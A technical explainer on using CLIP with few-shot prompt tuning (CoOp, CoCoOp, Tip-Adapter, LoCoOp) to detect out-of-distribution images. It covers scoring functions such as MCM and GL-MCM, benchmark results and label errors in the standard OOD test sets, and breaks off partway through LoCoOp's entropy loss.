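# Few-shot prompt learning for out-of-distribution detection with CLIP

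## What does it mean for CLIP to reject an unfamiliar image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier covers, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. The covered classes are called in-distribution (ID). CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can do this for photographs without any training on the user's own classes. Since 2023 researchers have tried to improve on that with few-shot prompt learning, which uses one to sixteen labelled images per class to tune a few vectors in CLIP's text input and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The tuned model may lose some of CLIP's ability to work with any list of classes, because it has adapted to one.

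### How CLIP assigns a class

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/16, the version that most work on OOD detection uses). Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how well the image and text match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs, and in each batch it raised every image's similarity to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

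To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text, or prompt, for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares the image with each prompt. A class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class for each. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3% over the class name alone. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with learnable vectors.

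A softmax function then converts the similarities into probabilities. With $M$ classes, similarity $s_m$ between the image and the prompt for class $m$, and a temperature $\tau$ that controls how sharply the function favours the largest value, the probability of class $m$ is

$$p(m \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_m/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1 over the $M$ classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) gives the example of a bird shown to a classifier whose only classes are headphone, cat, flamingo and butterfly. One class has to rank first even if they all match poorly. Suppose the similarities are 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. At a temperature of 0.01, the usual setting for classification, the class with similarity 0.21 still receives a probability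 of 64%.

An image is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it belongs to none of the classes named for the task. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) use this definition in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, regardless of what CLIP saw in pre-training. A photograph of a spaniel is therefore OOD for a classifier of car models and in-distribution (ID) for a classifier of dog breeds, though CLIP has surely processed thousands of spaniels. Older definitions compared a test image with the distribution of the training data, but Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that this comparison is of little use for a model with such broad pre-training.

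### Features for single patches

CLIP compares the prompts with the global feature, a vector that describes the whole image. Many methods for tuning CLIP also need a vector for each small region of the image, which CLIP can supply with almost no modification.

The last step of the image encoder is an attention layer, which blends information from all regions into one vector. It computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each region $i$, and a single query $q$ for the image as a whole. The match between query and key determines the region's weight $a_i$. The layer adds up the weighted values, and a linear projection $F$ carries the result into the space of the text vectors:

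$$x_{\text{global}} = F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\, F(v_i), \qquad a_i = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,k_i^{\top}}{C}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The second equality holds because $F$ is linear, and it is the useful one. Each $F(v_i)$ already lies in the same space as the text, so one can compare it with the class prompts directly. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, discarded the query, the keys and the weights and kept $F(v_i)$ as the feature of region $i$. That is the patch feature. The formula describes the versions of CLIP built on a convolutional network. In a Vision Transformer such as ViT-B/16 the query comes from a special token that stands for the whole image, and the layer also adds its input to its output, but the same extraction works. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and has a 14 by 14 grid of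 them, hence 196 patch features per image.

CLIP's training loss acts only on whole images and whole texts, so it is not obvious that the vectors for individual patches should mean anything. Zhou and colleagues matched every patch with class names and obtained usable maps of which object is where, with no further training. The more obvious method, using the attention layer's own output at each position, failed, which they attributed to pre-training having shaped only the query for the whole image. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) calls the technique a widely adopted reference for work on region-level prediction, though *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) describes its maps as noisy. The noise matters for OOD detection because several tuning methods use patch features to decide which parts of a training image are background.

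### Turning similarities into a score

The simplest way to reject an image would be to look at its highest similarity to any class prompt and refuse it if that value is low. On ImageNet this works badly. CLIP's similarities nearly all fall between 0.1 and 0.3, and the highest value for an ID image is often close to the highest value for an OOD image. Ming and colleagues instead proposed Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which takes the largest softmax probability:

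$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{m} \frac{\exp(s_m/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(s_j/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 1.$$

The score uses the classifier's formula, with the temperature raised from 0.01 to 1. An image of a listed class might have similarities of 0.28, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15 to four prompts. The exponentials are 1.323, 1.197, 1.185 and 1.162, which sum to 4.867, so the score is 1.323/4.867, or about 0.272. The unfamiliar image from before, with similarities 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, scores about 0.254. With a threshold of 0.26, the detector accepts the first image, labels it with its best-matching class, and rejects the second.

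Both numbers sit just above 0.25, the lowest score possible with four classes. For similarities this small, the score is approximately

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{M}\big(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\big),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all classes. MCM at temperature 1 therefore measures how far the best class stands out from the average one. Adding 0.05 to every similarity of the unfamiliar image would give it a top value of 0.26, and taking 0.03 off every similarity of the familiar image would lower its top value to 0.25. The raw maximum would now rank the two the wrong way round. Their MCM scores would not change at all, since softmax depends only on differences. The approximation also accounts for Ming and colleagues' finding that any temperature from 0.5 to 100 works about equally well: a higher temperature shrinks the differences between scores and leaves their order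 nearly the same.

Ming and colleagues also prove a result on when softmax helps. Their assumption is that an OOD image matches all the classes about equally, so that its second-highest similarity exceeds the remaining ones by less than some $\delta$ on average. If so, softmax scoring accepts no more OOD images than the raw maximum does, provided that the temperature is above

$$T = \frac{\lambda (M-1)(\lambda' + \delta - s_{2})}{M\lambda - 1},$$

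where $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$ are the thresholds with and without softmax and $s_2$ is the second-highest similarity. For 100 ImageNet classes they read off $\lambda \approx 0.011$, $\lambda' \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$ and $s_2 \approx 0.23$, which gives $T \approx 0.65$, safely under 1. The check is loose, as $s_2$ varies from image to image and they insert one typical value.

MCM has a weakness with cluttered pictures. The attention weights in the global feature have no information about which objects are on the user's list, so a small listed object among larger unlisted ones leaves little trace. Such pictures are common even in ImageNet, where most photographs in the "stretcher" class also show people. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, therefore added a second term, the same softmax maximum taken over all patches as well as all classes:

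$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \max_{m,\,i} \frac{\exp(s_{m,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(s_{j,i}/\tau)},$$

with $s_{m,i}$ the similarity between patch $i$ and the prompt for class $m$, and $\tau = 1$ again. A single patch that clearly matches one class is enough to lift the score. One of their examples is a photograph of a cradle that takes up only part of the frame, which MCM wrongly rejects. The patch term has the opposite fault. It scores each patch separately, and it wrongly rejects a photograph of a jacamar, a bird, that fills much of the picture. The sum gets both right.

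### Measuring rejection

An image is rejected if its score falls below a threshold, which by convention is set so that 95% of the ID images pass. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

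Suppose 18 of 20 ID images score above 0.265 and the other two score 0.258 and 0.251, while four OOD images score 0.262, 0.256, 0.253 and 0.250. FPR95 requires 19 of the 20 ID images to pass, so the threshold is 0.258. One of the four OOD images scores above it, so the FPR95 is 25%. The AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher, which here is 76 of 80, or 95%.

If the score of the ID image at 0.258 drops to 0.252, the threshold falls with it, three of the four OOD images pass, and the FPR95 jumps to 75%. The AUROC falls only to 92.5%. Having only four OOD images exaggerates the jump, but the pattern also holds on large test sets. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID images, so two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC and very different FPR95.

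### The standard benchmark and the untuned baselines

Most of the literature reports these two figures on one set of test images. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled it with ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as the ID data and four other collections as OOD data:

- iNaturalist, 10,000 images from 110 plant classes that ImageNet-1K lacks;
- SUN, 10,000 scene photographs from 50 nature-related categories such as forest and iceberg;
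- Places, 10,000 scene photographs from 50 categories;
- Textures, all 5,640 images of a collection of surface patterns.

The benchmark is still in use, and *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) lists the same four sets at the same sizes. The results below for untuned CLIP ViT-B/16 are the baseline that any tuned version has to beat. They come from Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), who ran both scores themselves in *LoCoOp*.

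| FPR95 / AUROC (%) | MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.94 / 94.61 | 15.18 / 96.71 |
| SUN | 37.67 / 92.56 | 30.42 / 93.09 |
| Places | 44.76 / 89.76 | 38.85 / 89.90 |
| Textures | 57.91 / 86.10 | 57.93 / 83.63 |
| Average | 42.82 / 90.76 | 35.47 / 90.83 |

Adding the patch term lowers the average FPR95 by more than seven points but leaves the average AUROC unchanged. It halves FPR95 on iNaturalist. On Textures it doesn't improve FPR95 and lowers AUROC by about two and a half points, which cancels the AUROC gains on the other datasets. The patch term is also a poor detector by itself. In the GL-MCM paper it has an average FPR95 of 73.59% and an AUROC of 73.73%, far worse than plain MCM. It does better when the ID images are crowded. Miyai and colleagues built a test from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which every ID image also contains at least one unlisted object.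 On this test FPR95 is 73.96% for MCM, 65.30% for the patch term alone, and 62.21% for the sum of the two.

Baseline results vary slightly between papers. Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 42.74% and an AUROC of 90.77% for MCM, practically the same as above. The GL-MCM paper reports 35.25% and 91.51% for GL-MCM on ImageNet, where it multiplies the patch term by 0.5 because most ImageNet photographs show one dominant object. Without the softmax, the raw maximum similarity performs much worse, with an FPR95 of 69.08% and an AUROC of 83.59%.

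The list of classes matters as much as the score. When Ming and colleagues used car models as the ID classes and kept the same four OOD collections, MCM had an average FPR95 of 0.08%. With 10 ImageNet classes it was 0.33%, and with 100 it was 32.58%. Forests and flowers look nothing like cars, and a short list gives an unfamiliar image few chances to match a class by accident. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues similarly criticize the standard benchmark because its OOD images are too far in meaning from ImageNet's classes. Newer tests therefore use near-OOD images, whose classes closely resemble the ID ones.

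A worse problem with the labels is that some OOD images contain ImageNet objects, even though Huang and Li chose the categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several common OOD sets, though not SUN, and found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. Some of the overlap is in the categories themselves, since Places has a hayfield category and ImageNet has a class for hay. Some is incidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

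By that count, a detector that correctly accepted every image containing an ImageNet object would have an FPR95 of nearly 60% on Places, worse than untuned MCM or GL-MCM. A lower FPR95 on Places therefore means closer agreement with the benchmark's labels, which only partly reflects better detection. The errors also distort comparisons between methods. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a conventional image classifier fell by 19.6 points with one scoring method and by 26.3 with another, so the mislabelled images had raised FPR95 more for the better-performing method. iNaturalist has the cleanest labels of the four sets. Given these errors, a difference of a point or two in the four-set average is weak evidence that one method detects better than another.

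### What the few-shot setting allows

Before 2023, most work on OOD detection with CLIP either used no training images, as in zero-shot methods such as MCM, or trained on all of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Full training had mixed results. Ming and colleagues trained a new classification layer on CLIP's frozen image features, which raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 67.01% to 79.39%. However, rejecting images by their largest softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 59.89%, much worse than untuned MCM. Using the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's outputs before the softmax, lowered the same model's FPR95 to 35.92%, level with untuned GL-MCM.

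The few-shot setting lies between the two. In training, the method may use 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images of each ID class (1,000 to 16,000 images for ImageNet-1K), but no OOD images. Testing uses the full test sets. Ming and Li in Wisconsin and Miyai and colleagues in Tokyo independently proposed the setting in June 2023. The Tokyo group argued that zero-shot methods suffer from a gap between CLIP's pre-training data and the user's images, and that full training takes a lot of resources and may destroy the rich representations that make CLIP worth using. Ming and Li asked how existing ways of tuning CLIP on a few images affect its ability to reject unfamiliar ones, which earlier studies of such tuning had not addressed because they focused on accuracy.

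According to the survey, few-shot detection had become the most active branch of OOD detection with CLIP by mid-2024. The survey's count includes methods that train nothing and only use the few images as references. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) defines the task as learning to separate ID from OOD images "without access to genuine OOD data". Because this definition excludes only genuine OOD data, a method can still use surrogate outliers, which it can cut out of the ID training images.

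## Does ordinary prompt tuning make CLIP better at rejection?

The simplest few-shot methods use no outliers. They tune the prompt so that CLIP classifies the labelled images more accurately, and the user then computes an ordinary score such as MCM with the tuned prompt in place of "a photo of a". Two such methods, CoOp and CoCoOp, came out of classification research in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, two groups measured how this tuning affects rejection, and later, more specialised detectors built on their results.

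### How CoOp and CoCoOp tune the prompt

The wording of a prompt can matter a good deal. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of object, adding the word "a" before the class name raises CLIP's accuracy by more than 5%. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the search for good wording with training. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), builds the prompt for class $m$ as

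$$t_m = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_N, c_m],$$

where $c_m$ is the embedding of the class name and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are learnable context vectors, the same for every class. The text encoder $g$ turns $t_m$ into a text vector, whose cosine similarity with the global feature of image $x$ is $s_m$. For a training image of class $y$, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_y/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

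Both encoders stay frozen, so the gradient passes back through the text encoder but changes only the context vectors. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp trains 8,192 parameters, compared with roughly 150 million in CLIP. It can also learn separate vectors for each class, but Zhou and colleagues found that this version mostly does worse than shared vectors with fewer than eight images per class, since it has far more parameters to fit.

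The derivative of the loss with respect to $s_m$ is $p_m/\tau$ for a wrong class and $(p_y - 1)/\tau$ for the right one. Training therefore raises an image's similarity to its own class and lowers its similarity to the others, most strongly to those to which CLIP assigns high probability. This widens the gap between the best class and the average class, which MCM measures, so there is some reason to expect ID images to score higher after tuning. The loss has no term for images outside the listed classes, so their scores may rise or fall.

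The same group soon found that CoOp's vectors fit the training classes too closely. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, tuned on some classes of a dataset and tested on its other classes. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy on those other classes was 74.22% for untuned CLIP and 63.22% for CoOp. Their remedy, CoCoOp, adds a small network $h_\theta$ that shifts all the context vectors by an amount that depends on the image:

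$$v_n(x) = v_n + h_\theta(x).$$

CoCoOp's network has two linear layers with a narrow layer between them. It takes the image feature as input and trains together with the prompt vectors. CoCoOp recovers most of the lost accuracy, reaching 71.69% on the other classes. It is slower than prompts that stay fixed after training, because the text encoder has to process every class prompt again for each image. On ImageNet-1K, Miyai and colleagues measured 149 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 2.59 milliseconds for fixed prompts.

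### An alternative that stores the images

Tuning the prompt is not the only way to use a few labelled images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, kept the handwritten prompt and stored the image features of the training images. A test image gets credit for a class if it resembles that class's stored images. With $D$ images per class and $x_{m,d}$ the stored feature of image $d$ of class $m$, the new similarity is

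$$s'_m = s_m + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(1 - \cos(x, x_{m,d}))\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly a stored image's contribution falls as its similarity decreases. At $\beta = 5$, a stored image with similarity 0.9 contributes 0.61 and one with similarity 0.5 contributes 0.08. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the stored images and the text.

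Tip-Adapter requires no training, while its variant Tip-Adapter-F fine-tunes the stored features with cross-entropy. With 100 classes and 16 images per class, Tip-Adapter-F has 819,200 trainable parameters, compared with 2,048 for CoOp with four context vectors. Both methods are useful controls for prompt tuning because they help separate the benefit of having labelled images from the benefit of learning a prompt.

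### Ming and Li's comparison

Ming and Li compared untuned CLIP, CoOp, CoCoOp and both Tip-Adapters on five ID datasets. Caltech-101 and ImageNet-1K cover many kinds of objects, while Food-101 (dishes), Oxford-Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Stanford-Cars (car models) are fine-grained. Each method used ViT-B/16 and 16 random images per class, and the OOD images came from the four collections of the standard benchmark. CoOp and CoCoOp had four context vectors that started as the embeddings of "a photo of a".

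They scored every model by the raw maximum similarity, by MCM, and by the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the MCM formula at CLIP's classification temperature of 0.01. The average FPR95 on Caltech-101 was as follows.

| FPR95 (%), Caltech-101 | Raw maximum | MCM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 37.96 | 15.28 | 17.88 |
| Tip-Adapter | 13.86 | 6.19 | 16.15 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 14.78 | 6.07 | 20.05 |
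| CoOp | 8.35 | 6.41 | 26.66 |
| CoCoOp | 5.94 | 5.02 | 19.13 |

With MCM, tuning cuts the share of accepted OOD images by more than half. Ming and Li conclude that prompt learning performs best, but its lead over the adapters is small. Tip-Adapter, without any training, has a lower FPR95 than CoOp and the highest AUROC of the five methods (98.75%, against 98.62% for CoCoOp and 98.47% for CoOp). Most of the gain on this dataset seems to come from having 16 labelled images per class, however they are used. *GP-Adapter* (2026) reports a similar result on ImageNet-1K, where an adapter that needs no gradient training performs about as well as CoOp and improves prompt-tuned models when combined with them.

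Prompt tuning had almost no room to improve on the fine-grained datasets. Using the raw maximum, untuned CLIP already had an FPR95 of 0.07% on Oxford-Pets, 0.07% on Stanford-Cars and 1.24% on Food-101. CoOp lowered this to 0.02% on cars and 0.36% on food, but raised it to 0.11% on pets, a difference of about ten images out of 35,640. MCM does slightly worse here than the raw maximum, with 3.02% for untuned CLIP on pets and 3.03% on food. A photograph of a cat matches every breed of cat fairly well, which raises the average similarity and shrinks the lead that MCM measures. With MCM, CoOp lowered these two figures to 0.77% and 2.71%, and Tip-Adapter lowered them to 0.24% and 1.59%. Baselines this low also vary between reports. Ming and colleagues had earlier reported 1.70% and 1.86% for untuned MCM on the same two datasets.

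### Why the choice of score matters

With MSP, CoOp has the highest FPR95 of the five methods, at 26.66%, nearly nine points worse than untuned CLIP. On Stanford-Cars, the same CoOp model has an FPR95 of 17.85% with MSP and 0.05% with MCM on the same images.

The temperature accounts for much of this. At 0.01 the softmax magnifies small differences so strongly that the result depends mostly on the best class's lead over its closest rival, whereas at 1 it depends on the lead over the average class. Suppose a list of four classes includes two car models that look alike, and a photograph of one of them has similarities of 0.30, 0.295, 0.20 and 0.20 to the classes. Its MSP is only 62%, because the other car model takes most of the remaining probability. A photograph of a forest with similarities of 0.21, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 gets 81%, so MSP ranks the forest as more familiar than the car. MCM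 correctly ranks the car higher, at 0.263 compared with 0.255 for the forest.

Training with cross-entropy can make the problem worse. According to Ming and colleagues, the loss pushes the right class's score far above the others, and applying a softmax to these scores exaggerates the model's confidence, including on unfamiliar images. The two versions of Tip-Adapter allow a rough check, since they differ only in whether they are trained. With MSP, the trained version did worse than the untrained one on all four datasets for which Ming and Li report MSP results, by 1 point (Oxford-Pets) to 10 points (Stanford-Cars). Prompt tuning with CoOp had less consistent effects, worsening MSP on three of the four datasets but improving it on Oxford-Pets, from 28.00% to 15.64%.

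MCM is not always the best of the three scores. When Ming and Li repeated the CoOp experiment on Caltech-101 with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the raw maximum had a lower FPR95 than MCM (12.65% versus 14.67%). MCM came out ahead with larger image encoders, and its FPR95 was 3.50% with the largest, ViT-L/14.

### What happens to the angles

Ming and Li explain the improvement geometrically. The raw maximum similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image and its nearest class prompt. On Caltech-101, prompt tuning reduced the average angle for ID images and increased it for OOD images. CoCoOp reduced the angle for ID images more than CoOp did. The shifts were only a few degrees, but that is a large part of CLIP's range, since nearly all of its similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, which corresponds to angles between 84 and 73 degrees.

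Both methods leave the image features unchanged, so only the directions of the class prompts change. The loss explains why the prompts turn towards the ID images, but it doesn't directly explain why they turn away from forests and flowers, which never appear in training as examples to reject. Saying that the prompts turn away from these images therefore describes the improvement without explaining it. Experiments are needed to show whether the same happens on harder tasks.

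### ImageNet-1K is harder

With 1,000 classes the benefit is smaller and depends on the number of training images. Ming and Li obtained an average FPR95 of 37.74% for 16-shot CoOp with MCM, about five points better than untuned CLIP and about seven better than CoOp with the raw maximum. Miyai and colleagues tested the whole range of shots and averaged three runs for each:

| CoOp on ImageNet-1K, FPR95 / AUROC (%) | MCM | GL-MCM |
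|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 42.82 / 90.76 | 35.47 / 90.83 |
| 1 shot | 44.81 / 90.03 | 36.58 / 90.25 |
| 2 shots | 41.85 / 90.46 | 36.91 / 90.14 |
| 4 shots | 40.39 / 90.92 | 33.82 / 90.98 |
| 8 shots | 38.52 / 91.29 | 31.80 / 91.47 |
| 16 shots | 36.83 / 91.93 | 30.67 / 91.82 |

Tuning the prompt with CoOp on one image per class makes CLIP slightly worse at rejection than the handwritten prompt does. It also lowers ID accuracy, which CoOp was designed to improve, from 67.01% to 66.23%. From four shots on, tuning improves rejection with both MCM and GL-MCM. Even so, 16-shot CoOp with MCM, tuned on 16,000 labelled images, has a slightly higher FPR95 than untuned CLIP with GL-MCM, though CoOp's AUROC is about a point better. Combining tuning with GL-MCM's patch term lowers FPR95 further, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. At 16 shots, CoCoOp does slightly better than CoOp,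 with an FPR95 of 35.53% for MCM.

More than three quarters of the average FPR95 improvement comes from one test set, Textures. Between untuned CLIP and 16-shot CoOp with MCM, FPR95 on Textures falls from 57.91% to 39.33%. On the other three sets, which show plants and nature scenes, it falls by only 2.9 points (iNaturalist), 1.7 (Places) and 0.7 (SUN). AUROC on those three sets gets slightly worse, for instance dropping from 92.56% to 92.29% on SUN. About a quarter of the images in Textures contain objects from ImageNet classes, so some of the gain there may come from rejecting images that a good detector should accept.

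One-shot results can also vary considerably from run to run. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, over repeated runs of Local-Prompt, another few-shot method, the standard deviation of average FPR95 is 2.75 points at one shot and 0.24 at 16 shots. If CoOp varies as much, its one-shot loss of two points may be due to chance, but its 16-shot gain of six points is unlikely to be.

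Ming and Li also tested 16-shot CoOp on two OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. ImageNet-O was built to be difficult, using natural images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake for familiar ones, while OpenImage-O is a varied selection from a large public image collection. MCM had the lowest FPR95 of the three scores on both sets, with 61.50% on ImageNet-O and 36.68% on OpenImage-O. MSP had the highest, with 77.20% and 56.89%. Even with MCM, the tuned CLIP still accepted most of the ImageNet-O images. The comparison has no untuned baseline, so it doesn't show whether tuning helped.

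### Do class prompts absorb the background?

Miyai and colleagues suggest why CoOp rejects less well than it classifies. CoOp moves the text vector of a class towards the global features of its training images, and those features also encode the grass, sky, furniture and other objects in the images. The text vector may therefore take in some of the background. An unfamiliar image with a similar background would then match the class too well and pass the threshold.

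The arithmetic of CLIP makes this possible. Since the global feature is roughly a weighted sum of patch features, the similarity to the right class is approximately

$$s_y \propto \sum_i a_i \, g(t_y)\cdot F(v_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight of patch $i$ and $F(v_i)$ is its feature. Training raises the whole sum, and the loss does not distinguish a patch of dog from a patch of lawn. The uneven results on ImageNet also fit this explanation, since CoOp gains least on SUN and Places, which consist of the kind of scenery that appears behind ImageNet's objects.

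However, the effect may be limited. Cross-entropy training also lowers each image's similarity to the wrong classes. If lawns appear equally often behind dogs and horses, matching lawns does not help tell the two apart, so it does not lower the loss. Only a background that is typical of certain classes helps. Moreover, CoOp's context vectors are the same for all classes, so they cannot separately store an association between dogs and lawns. They can only change how the text encoder represents each class name.

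There is little direct evidence that CoOp learns to rely on backgrounds. Its learned vectors cannot simply be read as words. When Zhou and colleagues looked up the nearest words to the vectors, a few were relevant, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but the sequences made no sense, and they drew no firm conclusion. Heat maps of the image regions that drive a prediction give some support. *ArGue* (2023) shows CoOp's emphasis moving from the object to the background, but these are selected pictures, and the same comparison shows untuned CLIP depending on backgrounds too. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) also finds that CLIP's features carry misleading correlations before any tuning. Some of the dependence that people attribute to CoOp may therefore come from pre-training.

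A measurement over whole test sets suggests the opposite. *FVG-PT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a segmentation model to cut out the main object of each image, then compared CLIP's class probabilities for the full image and the cut-out. A larger Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two means the background affects the prediction more. On Caltech-101 and Flowers102, a set of flower species, the divergence was smaller for CoOp than for untuned CLIP, so by this measure tuning made the predictions depend less on the background. However, a model that becomes more accurate will tend to give the same confident answer to both versions of an image, which also lowers the divergence. The measurement also covers only images of the listed classes, so a tuned prompt could still match an unfamiliar meadow too well.

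The closest experiment on rejection involves a trained classification layer rather than tuned prompts. Ming and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the habitat behind it, and tested on images with the same habitats but no bird, such as a boat on water. At the usual threshold, untuned CLIP with MCM accepted 5.87% of these images, while a classification layer trained on CLIP's image features accepted 39.57%. The gap could arise because training ties classes to their backgrounds, or because the trained layer used MSP, which often does badly after cross-entropy training whatever the background. The comparison cannot separate these two causes.

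Miyai and colleagues support their explanation mainly with results from their own method, LoCoOp, which adds a loss that keeps class prompts away from background patches. LoCoOp lowers the 16-shot FPR95 with MCM from 36.83% to 33.98%. This improvement makes it more credible that CoOp's prompts absorb background, but doesn't establish it, because training on examples of things to reject could improve rejection even if the prompts had absorbed none.

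## How can background patches stand in for unfamiliar images?

LoCoOp (Local regularized Context Optimization), by Miyai and colleagues, adds one loss to CoOp. It computes CoOp's usual loss on the whole training image and the extra loss on patches of the same image that seem unrelated to its class. These patches serve as surrogate outliers, which are examples that no class prompt should match. The survey by Miyai and colleagues describes LoCoOp as the simplest prompt learning method for few-shot detection, and many later methods change one part of it. Training on examples to reject predates CLIP, and the earlier work gives some idea of what makes a good outlier.

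### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained image classifiers on a second collection of images that had no overlap with the images used for testing. They added a term to the loss that acts only on those outliers $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(m \mid x')\Big].$$

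The outlier term is smallest when every class receives the same probability, $1/M$, so the classifier learns to spread probability evenly across the classes for images it should reject. This makes the largest softmax probability a better score for detecting those images. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of very small photographs) and from 64.9% to 92.2% for one trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution).

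The outliers had to be realistic, but they did not have to resemble the test images. A classifier of house-number digits whose only training outliers were natural photographs also got better at rejecting emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead used ID images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Images from a generative network raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, whereas real images raised it to 97.2%.

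The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to AUROC but accounts for how rare the outliers are, was 78.5% with outliers from 10 classes and 85.1% with 30. It hardly improved beyond 50 classes.

The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) reports that methods trained on outliers generally do better because they have more data to learn from. The few-shot setting rules out a separate outlier collection, but background patches meet some of the same requirements, since they come from real photographs and are plentiful. With 16 images for each of 1,000 classes and 196 patches per image, there are 3.1 million patches from which to draw them. Background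 patches are less varied than that number suggests, because they mostly show scenery, surfaces and incidental objects. Few would contain, say, an animal that ImageNet does not list.

### How LoCoOp picks the patches

Each training image comes with a label for the whole image and no information about where the object is. LoCoOp uses CLIP itself to find out. It compares every patch feature with every class prompt and applies the usual softmax, which turns the similarities $s_{m,i}$ between patch $i$ and the class prompts into probabilities $p_i(m \mid x)$. It then ranks the classes for that patch from the most probable to the least. The patch counts as background if the image's true class $y$ ranks below place $K$:

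$$J = \{\, i : \operatorname{rank}\big(p_i(y \mid x)\big) > K \,\}.$$

Miyai and colleagues set $K = 200$, so a patch is background only if at least 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K match it better than the true class does. Calling a patch background whenever the true class fails to come first would be impractical, because ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a patch showing only an ear or some fur may match dozens of other breeds better than the right one.

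In a task whose classes are dog, cat, car and boat, with $K = 2$, a corner patch in a photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.18 to dog, 0.19 to cat, 0.21 to car and 0.22 to boat. At the usual temperature of 0.01, the probabilities are 1.3% for dog, 3.5% for cat, 25.6% for car and 69.6% for boat. Dog ranks fourth, outside the top two, so the patch counts as background, and it could well show water or a road. CLIP's patch features are noisy, so the rule sometimes picks a patch of the object itself. Several later methods address this problem.

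### Flattening the probabilities

LoCoOp trains the prompts so that no class stands out on a background patch. It measures flatness by the entropy,

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_i(m \mid x)\,\log p_i(m \mid x),$$

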